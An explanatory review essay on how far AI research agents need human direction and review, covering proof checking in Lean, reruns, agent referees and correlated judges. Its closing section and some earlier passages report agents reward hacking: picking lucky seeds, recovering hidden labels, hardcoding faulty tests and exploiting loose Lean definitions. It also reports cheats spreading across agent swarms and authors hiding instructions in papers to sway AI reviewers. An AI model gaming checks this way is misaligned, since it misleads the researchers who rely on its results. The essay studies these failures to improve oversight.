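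Suppose full training takes two hours per idea, testing an idea's assumption takes ten minutes, and eight of ten ideas rest on a false assumption. An agent that runs full training for all ten ideas needs 20 hours, while one that tests the assumptions first and runs full training only for the remaining two needs less than six.

Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, and others sounded principled but did not work. Because the ideas came from Claude, the result shows that agents make less progress when they are committed to ideas before seeing any evidence. It provides little evidence about whether people's ideas are worse than an agent's. Both findings come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them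 at full scale.

They also don't support leaving the agents entirely undirected. In the same study, the vague directions that helped the agents came from people. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that anyone with ideas offer them, as long as the agents remain free to explore others. Some structure also helps. Station's agents recovered more of the published findings when a Supervisor agent made them commit to a project for a fixed time. A rule that stops an agent from abandoning an idea after one bad result seems useful, but a rule that fixes the order of its steps hinders the agent.

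The two positions agree more about ideas than they first appear to. They differ mainly on whether people should inspect and correct work in progress.

### What scientists want to check, and what checking costs

Many scientists are unwilling to give up that control. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about the agents they would accept in their own work. Many were happy to let agents handle large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and repetitive administration. But they wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. Several checked AI answers against the original publications. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

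Ai2 groups these concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A more accurate agent would help with validation, but it could still read confidential patient records without permission. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment hardly tests this reason for supervision, because their agents worked on theory. Even so, interviews with 17 people can show what scientists want, but not whether their supervision improves the results.

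*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the seven hours, someone who spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. Checking therefore seems well worth the time in ordinary use of AI.

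These figures may not carry over to swarms. The survey covers all kinds of AI use, and a scientist can check one analysis the same afternoon, which is impossible with 45 papers. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Moreover, time spent checking doesn't measure how many errors people catch. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites interviews with 14 scientists whose checks on AI-written code were mostly informal. They ran the code and looked at the output, read it line by line, or asked the tool to explain itself, though that last method is hardly an independent check.

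Occasionally, though, a correction makes a discovery possible. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, describes how Philine Guckelberger, a molecular geneticist at Stanford, gave Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. The system at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. It found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after a scientist corrected this. Guckelberger may be better than most users at spotting such omissions, because she appears to be a fellow at the laboratory that built Robin, according to FutureHouse's profile *Philine Guckelberger*.

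This correction required knowledge of the data, not a new hypothesis. A note about the column at the start might have worked as well, and Gusev and Bernal Neira would count that as providing resources. But a scientist can't always predict what an agent will overlook. With 30 million rows and many columns, it may be much easier to notice an omission in the first result than to write instructions that prevent every omission. That is a reason to check results early rather than approve every step or leave the agents entirely alone.

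The machine-learning papers that experts rejected in the shadow evaluations suggest the same thing. A researcher who had checked the work after the first day could have told the agents to go back to their promising hypotheses with better data. Nobody has tested whether this would have made the papers good enough to accept. A useful experiment would give three groups of agents the same model and question. One group would have no human contact, one would have a short consultation with a person each day, and one would need a person's approval at every step. Experts would then grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

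### Choosing the question

The right amount of direction probably also depends on the stage of research. In a common view, expressed in *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), AI explores and carries out the work on a large scale, while people frame the problems, exercise critical judgment, answer for the results and connect disciplines. Leaving the connection of disciplines to people already looks doubtful, since drawing on many fields is one of agents' clearest strengths. Assigning the other roles to people needs evidence too. What agents currently do is a poor guide to what they do well because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, the stages with the most autonomous activity are not always the ones with the soundest checks.

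People still choose most questions, at least in outline. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked it to propose broad directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they usually brought the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. This shows whom scientists trust to choose questions, but not whose questions are better. Two of the three researchers work for OpenAI, and the third is its contractor.

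Agents can choose research questions when people let them. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a project in which GPT-5.4 and the company's own system picked the research area, proposed and rated experiments, and ran them in an automated laboratory. The project improved a known chemical reaction. This is a company's account of one success, and it doesn't compare the agents' questions with those chemists would have picked. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents also chose all their own problems, but whether they chose well has yet to be checked.

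People therefore have the better record, but mostly because they have made nearly all the choices. AI may also affect what people choose. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues saw a tilt towards safer questions. A fair comparison would have experts and agents each list problems in one field, give both lists to the same swarm, and have other experts judge the results.

### Building the measure

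When agents work without supervision, people direct them mainly by choosing the measure of success, which determines what counts as an answer.

Anthropic's August study used the geometric mean to score methods across benchmarks. Suppose method A closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, while method B closes 40% on all three. A has the higher ordinary average (53% to 40%), but B has the higher geometric mean (40% to 0%), so the agents had to look for methods like B. The geometric mean is the right choice if a model that still deceives people in one kind of situation is not yet fixed. Someone who wanted to reduce the total amount of deception might reasonably prefer A. More data could not settle this disagreement, because it is about the goal of the research.

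A measure also depends on assumptions about the data. AutoDiscovery, an agent from Ai2, tests hypotheses on a dataset and ranks the results by "Bayesian surprise", the gap between what its model predicted and what the data showed. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a University of Washington course in which students ran AutoDiscovery on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor designs. About half of the agent's hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. On real measurements from reactor physics, it found about 15 promising leads. The students traced the failure on simulated data to the measure, which judges surprise against real-world measurements. Someone would have had to understand both the measure and where the data came from to foresee this.

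Even specialists often fail to foresee such problems. Wen and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from their datasets, but on the mathematics task their agents discovered that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. An agent could therefore get a high PGR by counting answers, which would not show that a weak teacher can train a strong student. Partly for this reason, the researchers had the agents develop methods on the task about users' preferences instead.

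Agents don't yet seem better than people at this stage. Station's agents, for example, drifted from explaining how networks represent time to improving the networks' memory, which was easier to score. But nobody has directly compared measures that agents designed with ones that people designed. For now, it may be best for people to choose the measure and then, before the real run begins, have agents spend some time looking for ways to score well on it without answering the question.

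### Generating ideas and running experiments

The case for close direction is weakest for generating ideas. In the August study, agents that started from experienced researchers' ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own. Starting from a person's idea can also exclude alternatives. 张 gives the example of Dewpoint Therapeutics, which was exploring how to dissolve condensates, droplet-like clusters of molecules in cells. Co-Scientist suggested sticking them together instead, which might stop the cell from reading the cancer gene *MYC*. The laboratory had never considered this, and an agent strictly instructed to find ways to dissolve condensates would not have proposed it. The researchers find the idea attractive in principle, but that doesn't show that it works.

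The Riemann hypothesis is the best counterexample. Claude's attempt without mathematical guidance produced only a new bound, while the later proof began with Alpöge's plan. Other things changed between the two, but it still seems reasonable to think that an expert's plan can matter a great deal on the hardest problems. Many scientists would prefer to keep this part of the work anyway. In the study *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers described their thinking as they worked. They readily used AI to find papers and to write, but some resisted using it for ideas, and none relied on it for a whole project.

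For experiments on a computer, agents already do most of the work well, and more supervision would mainly slow them down. Laboratory experiments still need people. 张 describes a test in July 2026 in which an agent system called Biomni planned a gene-editing procedure, from the DNA sequence to the test for success, but could not carry it out. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, compares such plans to a soufflé recipe given to an inexperienced cook. The plan may include every step, but someone still has to notice when something goes wrong and adjust.

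Automated laboratories can take over some of this. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. In LabOS, another system that 张 describes, agents supervise the scientist instead of the other way around. They watch as the scientist works at the bench in smart glasses, and give a warning if the experiment departs from the plan.

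### Interpreting results and deciding what matters

People have a clearer advantage in interpretation, which was the weakest part of Kosmos's reports and a common source of errors in the Society of 936. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which reviews AI systems at every stage of research, concludes more generally that they are better at producing research than at verifying it.

An agent can compute a correlation in minutes, but someone has to recognise when it doesn't establish a cause. In an example from the AutoDiscovery course, the system found that routine tests of a lithium battery's health might wear the battery out. This is an interesting lead, but the same correlation could appear if laboratories test batteries more often when they already seem to be failing. Ai2 notes that only a controlled experiment could confirm the finding, such as one that assigns identical batteries to frequent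 or infrequent testing.

There is much less evidence that people are good at deciding which results matter. The experts who compared Robin's drug proposals often contradicted their own earlier choices, and Evans found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste at all or "just diversity", because an elegant idea can do worse than a simple one. That is a fair question where a program can score every idea, but diversity alone is little help to a laboratory that can afford to test only five drugs, or in a field where the importance of a result only becomes clear years later.

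This decision depends on what people want from research as well as on how able the agents are. For example, a better forecast of the results would help people choose whether to spend a budget on a rare disease or a common one, but it wouldn't settle the choice. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't expect agents to remain worse than people at judging importance, but they still think people should decide what research is for. If scientists don't set the direction, the agents and the few organisations able to run them on a large scale will do it by default.

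### Where the next supervisors will come from

These decisions require skills that take years to learn, and researchers have traditionally learned them by doing the small, well-defined tasks that agents now do. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that newcomers would have to start with a group leader's work, choosing directions and judging other people's results. They cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to a model did better on exercises than students without one, but worse once they lost access. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well afterwards as students who had never had a model.

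One early-career biologist interviewed by Ai2 deliberately limits AI use while learning skills to pass on to students. Students in the AutoDiscovery course instead practised evaluating the agent's hypotheses by checking each against physics, the literature and sometimes their own experiments. This trains the judgment people need to supervise agents, but there is no evidence yet that it can replace years of doing research, and Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested method that can.

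## Whether results can be trusted without a human reviewer

Even well-trained supervisors could not read everything that agents now produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, still have months of checking left. Either most such results will have to wait, or people will have to rely on some unchecked results.

Results can be checked at three levels. Mechanical checks use programs to verify a proof, rerun a computation or run a test. Agents can judge matters that a program cannot settle, such as whether an argument is sound. People can make the same judgments, but more slowly.

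Mechanical checks are the most reliable kind, but they cover the narrowest questions. Suppose agents report that their new route planner cuts a delivery company's fuel use by 20%. A program can rerun the code and confirm the figure, but this would not reveal that the agents compared their planner with one that nobody has used since the 1990s. An agent or a person who reads the code might notice that.

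### What a proof assistant guarantees

The strongest mechanical check is a proof assistant such as Lean. It works roughly as follows:

1. The author writes the claim in Lean's formal language, together with any definitions it needs. A claim about prime numbers, for example, needs a definition of "prime".
2. The author writes the proof as code. The proof can use results from a large shared library that Lean has already checked.
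3. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it.
4. On request, Lean lists every axiom the proof depends on, including anything it assumes without proof.

If the proof passes and uses only the standard axioms, the formal statement is true unless the kernel has a fault. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or follow its reasoning. Mathematicians could therefore accept 17 million lines of code for the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

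Human reviewers struggle with long proofs. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it. A team then spent more than a decade translating the proof for a proof assistant, finishing in 2014. In 2026 OpenAI took only 17 hours to formalise and check its Navier–Stokes proof in the proof assistant Lean, so researchers no longer have to reserve this kind of check for a few famous theorems.

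The list of axioms is essential because Lean has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result and prove it later. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested three small open models on several sets of problems. One, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, seemed to solve 44 of 659 university competition problems. The code ran without errors, and the usual scan found no placeholders. But the list of axioms showed that 19 of the 44 proofs depended on the placeholder, which a known fault in how Lean handled one command had hidden from the scan.

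More attempts increased the share of solutions that were false. When the model wrote one complete proof after another, raising the limit from 32 to 128 attempts per problem increased genuine solutions from 9 to 10 and false ones from 4 to 8. The other two models produced no such false proofs on any test, so 19 in 44 is not a typical rate. Catching these false proofs takes only one extra line of code per proof.

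### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A harder problem is that Lean checks the proof of the statement it receives, which may not be the statement the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To express "*n* is even", an author should write that 2 divides *n*. Suppose the author reverses the two and writes that *n* divides 2. The formal statement is now:

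*For every whole number n, if n is greater than 2 and n divides 2, then n is the sum of two primes.*

No number greater than 2 divides 2, so no number meets the conditions and the statement is vacuously true. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and the list of axioms would look normal, but the author would have proved nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

A faulty definition can cause the same problem. If the definition of "prime" is so loose that every number counts as prime, the conjecture becomes trivial. For example, 10 would be the sum of the "primes" 1 and 9. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

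Honest mistakes of this kind are also common. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including conditions that nothing can meet. In another project, on the physics of large numbers of particles, a theorem was supposed to hold for a whole class of functions, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, that a recent OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication states a theorem that differs from the one its Lean code proves.

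One easy safeguard is to require a second proof that at least one object meets the conditions. This would have exposed the reversed Goldbach statement but not the problem with the theorem about functions, because the zero function meets that theorem's conditions. Someone would have had to ask for a nontrivial example, and knowing what counts as trivial requires some understanding of the subject.

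A person or an agent still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. This is far less work than reviewing the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. For the drafts that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents backed with Lean proofs, this check would replace the most laborious part of the reviewer's work.

The same approach can work in sciences whose reasoning is mathematical. Researchers have used Lean to write out two standard theories of how gases stick to surfaces, with every assumption explicit. Lean can confirm that the equations follow from those assumptions, but only experiments can show whether a real surface behaves that way. Formalisation can also reveal problems in accepted work. Physicists relied on the generalised quantum Stein's lemma for thirteen years before anyone found a gap in its proof. When researchers checked a new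 proof in Lean, they found further small imprecisions.

### What a rerun catches and what it misses

Most research does not consist of theorems. For computational work, the closest equivalent to a proof check is a rerun, in which someone runs a paper's code and data again and compares the output with the published numbers. People rarely do this, because it can take days or weeks per paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the materials behind 204 articles from the journal *Science* and were able to reproduce the findings of about one in four.

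Agents make it much easier to rerun a paper's calculations. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Not every concern will be a real error, but few of these papers would otherwise have had their calculations rerun.

Some systems now run such checks while writing a paper. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes agents that turn a research project into a finished manuscript under the rule "decide in code whatever code can decide". A program checks that each number can be recomputed from the results and that each quotation appears in the abstract it is attributed to. Agents judge only what requires reading, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence. If an agent objects to a sentence, the program checks that the sentence is in the manuscript.

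A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that it was the right code to run. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes experiments that Claude designed and ran under a researcher's direction. In one of them, models produced 384 readings of the wrong program, and every automated check passed. Each check tested whether the code was identical in all conditions of the experiment, and it was, because every condition showed the same wrong program.

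The Society of 936 agents produced worse examples. Maier describes three studies that agents submitted to the Society's own journal:

- In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- In another, the instructions gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In a third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Rerunning any of these would have reproduced the reported numbers. The agent that edited the journal found all three problems within 15 minutes by reading the code. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

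Readers also need a record of a rerun to judge whether to trust it. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous web page that attracted wide attention shortly before the American midterm elections. The page's author had one agent based on Claude and another based on ChatGPT repeat the analyses in papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and had a third agent check the results. The page listed problems with the papers, but its author released no code or data. Kelkar, a colleague of both economists, points out that nobody could check the audit. Readers therefore could not tell whether the agents were right, even if all three agreed.

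Laboratory results are even harder to check, because no program can repeat a physical experiment. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one agent ran the instrument and wrote reports, and other agents assessed the measurements from those reports. The raw counts of light particles stayed on the instrument's computer. If the first agent had misread the counts, the others would have had little chance of noticing.

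### Agent reviewers that read and agent reviewers that run code

The Society's journal provides the clearest evidence on what agents can do as reviewers. One laboratory founded it in the last week of the study, and it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. These figures don't show whether the reviews are worth reading.

In one test, referees who saw only the text of each manuscript caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The objection was therefore almost useless for identifying broken drafts. If half of all drafts are broken, a draft that draws the objection has about a 52% chance of being broken, and one that does not has about a 45% chance.

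The corrected drafts confused the referees by openly describing the limitation. The journal's editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A good human referee might also mention a limitation the author had admitted, but would usually treat it differently from a concealed one. Sixteen pairs of drafts is a small sample, so the exact rates could be quite different in a larger test.

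The referees' criticisms became much more useful when someone tested them. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that came with the studies.

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees had often identified real problems, but nobody could tell from the text alone which criticisms were right. The referees' own ratings were only a rough guide. An editor who followed up only the criticisms rated major would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. The scripts could contain mistakes too. Testing was also easier than it would be for most published papers, because most of the studies used small models and came with complete code and data.

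Reviews based on reading a paper also depend heavily on which model reads it. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI, three models given identical instructions scored 253 papers on a scale of 1 to 6. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. The models did catch definite errors, such as a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

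These models are old, but models still disagree. Torres describes a preprint from autumn 2026 in which review recommendations for the same papers varied by a factor of six between models, so an author who could choose the reviewing model could largely determine the recommendation.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer directly by putting instructions to it in their paper. The organisers of Agents4Science found two submissions that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers this way, and Torres reports newer cases in which authors hid such instructions in published figures.

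A subtler problem is that when a system revises its work to satisfy its own reviewer, some of the changes may win approval without improving the work. ScientistTwo, which improves on published machine-learning methods, used one AI reviewer during development and kept another separate. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the internal reviewer accepted 92% of the finished papers and the separate one accepted 72%. The separate reviewer may simply have been stricter, but such changes would also be expected to produce some gap, so only the separate reviewer's verdict is much use as evidence.

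### Why nine reviewers can be worth two

Using several agent reviewers can compensate for the unreliability of one if their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it only 2.7% of the time, and nine almost never will. But if they all tend to overlook the same kind of error, the ninth reviewer will probably miss it for the same reason as the first.

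A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much this matters:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated and *n* reviewers are worth *n* independent votes. If ρ is 1, they always make the same mistakes and are together worth one vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. When the judges had to choose the better of two answers, ρ was about 0.44, which made them worth about two votes, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.

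Agreement among such judges is much weaker evidence than it looks. In the main experiment, all nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. The majority vote did about as well as the best single judge (72.0% against 71.8%), though nobody would know in advance which judge was best.

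Adding more models of the same kind barely helps. As the number of judges *n* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.44 a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.3 independent votes. In the main experiment, five judges already provided about 90% of the value of nine.

Using reviewers from different developers helped little, even though the companies train their models separately. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, and two from different developers had an average of 0.39. By the formula, a pair from one developer counts as 1.39 independent votes and a mixed pair as 1.44. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel's total fell to 1.93 independent votes.

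So it makes sense to mix models from different developers when doing so has no downside, but each new developer should not count as a new independent opinion. MoltJournal, a server where agents review one another's papers, draws its reviewers from different model families where possible. By Kohli's figures, this would make its panels only slightly more independent. Adding a model that is a poor judge can also make results worse. In Vamshi and Yang's experiments, using a second developer's model to critique proof plans raised the success rate from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using a third developer's model lowered it to 82.7%.

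Kohli's tasks were short classification problems, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and most of the models are now outdated. Errors in reviewing whole papers may be more or less correlated than errors on those tasks. The scores of the three reviewers at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48, but the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Good reviewers' scores should correlate anyway, because they should agree about which papers are better.

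A different kind of check is likely to add more than another model. With a ρ of 0.39, a tenth judge would add about 0.03 independent votes, whereas a check whose mistakes were unrelated to the models' would add one. A rerun or a formal proof comes close to this, because it fails for different reasons than a model that misreads an argument. People may also help. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of item. The comparison with models is biased towards people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people in the same pool had chosen, but the difference is large enough that some of it is probably real.

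### Judging which research is worth doing

A result can be correct without being useful. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed papers for Agents4Science, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important". She added that AI's technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment. A referee who judges research by the quality of its writing and statistics could easily approve such papers.

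Researchers have begun to test whether models have this kind of judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on taste in experiments. It also cites TASTE, which tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals.

Such tests need a lot of questions. Suppose a model is shown 100 pairs of proposals and picks the experts' favourite in 60 of them. That may be luck, because someone tossing a coin would usually pick the favourite between 40 and 60 times.

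However, scientists tend to favour ideas that resemble their own, so a model whose judgments differ from the experts' may sometimes be right. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing judgments of importance with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated a result. That would be a better standard, but it takes years to apply.

Models can also get such questions right only because of the order of the options. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 choices between two options in research and engineering, and notes that swapping the options changes many models' answers. It asks every question twice, once in each order, and counts only questions that a model gets right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% on an ordinary test and 0% on this one. Anyone who uses agents to rank research proposals should do the same, since it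 takes only one extra question per comparison.

### How human review compares

The case for human review is weaker because human reviewers do not find most errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three trials in which experimenters planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many each reviewer found.

| Year | Reviewers | Planted errors | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 |
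| 1998 | 203 | 10 | About a third |
| 2008 | 522 | 9 | 2.6 |

Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors. In the first trial, 16% of reviewers found no errors. In the second, 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Short training courses helped only modestly. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the errors, together they would still miss about a third.

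The Society's referee agents caught 11 of 16 flaws, about twice the rate of the human reviewers, but they raised the same objection to most of the corrected drafts. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error, so the higher rate doesn't show that agents are better reviewers. The human figures cover only the errors people found, not how often they objected to sound work. The human trials also all took place in medicine, long before reviewers could use AI.

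Direct comparisons of AI and human peer reviews give mixed results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors considered the human reviews unusually good. They also cite two recent studies with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

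But editors may rate a review highly even if it misses errors. Two studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite come closer to measuring whether agents find errors. In one, an agent's audit matched a human audit on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes in both audits. In the other, agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Agents in the Society's own studies had the same weakness, in that they reproduced their numbers accurately but misinterpreted them.

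For now, whether a result can be trusted without a human reviewer depends on the kind of claim. A formal proof needs no human reviewer once someone has confirmed that it proves the intended statement. An agent that runs the code probably checks a computation better than the average human referee, who rarely runs code. Relying on agents alone is hardest to justify for claims about what a result means or whether it matters, although human reviewers are far from dependable on those too.

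Human reviewers also risk their reputations when they approve flawed work, which gives them a reason to be careful that an agent does not have. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that people can measure an agent's error rate directly, and that this is better evidence than a reputation that hardly anyone checks. That is a good argument about reliability, but it does not settle who is responsible when a result is wrong. They accept that a person or an institution must still answer for acting on an agent's review, as journal editors do now.

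## Agents that cheat or overstate their results

Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes, but agents that work towards a score also produce false results through reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The check doesn't catch these results because they score well on it.

Suppose a company asks agents to reduce the average waiting time on its phone line. One agent proposes a better staff rota. Another proposes disconnecting every caller after two minutes, which would lower the average much further. A program that ranks proposals by average waiting time will favor disconnecting callers, even if neither agent meant to deceive anyone.

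The more proposals the agents try, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one relies on such a shortcut. If each proposal has a 1% chance of relying on one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 10 proposals does, and about a 95% chance with 300. A longer search also finds more good ideas, but the number of staff limits how much a better rota can improve the score, and disconnecting callers can improve it beyond that limit.

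### Shortcuts that the researchers did not foresee

The nine agents that beat two Anthropic researchers at weak-to-strong training are a well-documented case. Wen and colleagues describe several ways in which these agents raised the score without finding better ways for the student to learn from its weak teacher:

- On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer every time.
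- On the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many models, so that no single model's style would give away the answer. The agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were right more often.
- Agents also wrote tests for the code, ran them, and read off which solutions worked.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. It kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

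The agents also recovered some of the hidden test labels.

Picking the best random seed makes luck look like progress. Suppose a change to the training makes no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 10 runs will be 1.5 points above the true level, the best of 100 about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An agent that reports only its best run will seem to have found an improvement, and the improvement will seem larger the more runs it does.

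Running the code is less obviously wrong, since a programmer would also run code to find out whether it works. It was a hack because the researchers were using the coding task to stand in for future work that nobody can check so easily, where a method that depends on running the code would be useless. The scoring program could not take this purpose into account.

Among other precautions, the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't succeed by assuming solutions to hard problems were wrong. But none of them predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic could disqualify only the entries it detected, and it may have missed others.

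Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the agents had about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents submitted more carefully but still used the same hacks.

Some methods that exploited patterns in the original data also scored well on new data the researchers had set aside, which consisted of mathematics problems from a different source and harder coding problems. This is probably because the researchers had built the new sets in much the same way. If the most common answer is usually right in both sets, a test on the second set can't expose an agent that relies on that answer.

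### How one agent's cheat reaches the others

Agents in a swarm share what they find, which can include ways to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. For example, a test might require an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2. An honest agent would report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade adding a line that returned 5 for those two numbers, but a cheating agent would do so to pass.

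In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
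| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are convincing because Vaid also showed agents identical code and changed only the label. Agents sometimes cheated without a planted example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

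Agents seem to treat the acceptance label partly as permission to cheat, since they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. But the record also contained code that passed a test that could only be passed by cheating, which would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, the cheat did not spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

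The weak-to-strong agents also shared findings and code, so a shortcut that one of them found could have reached the other eight. A shared forum's record of failed attempts saves agents from repeating them, but it can also let agents copy cheats that were rejected. Whoever runs the forum could keep a description of each failure and delete the code, though Vaid notes that nobody yet knows whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

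Warnings work much better before a cheat is accepted than after. When an honest agent warned about the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that had been accepted into the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before work is accepted. In the swarm that took shortcuts in its Lean definitions, some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

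It may also help to start each new problem with fresh agents. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

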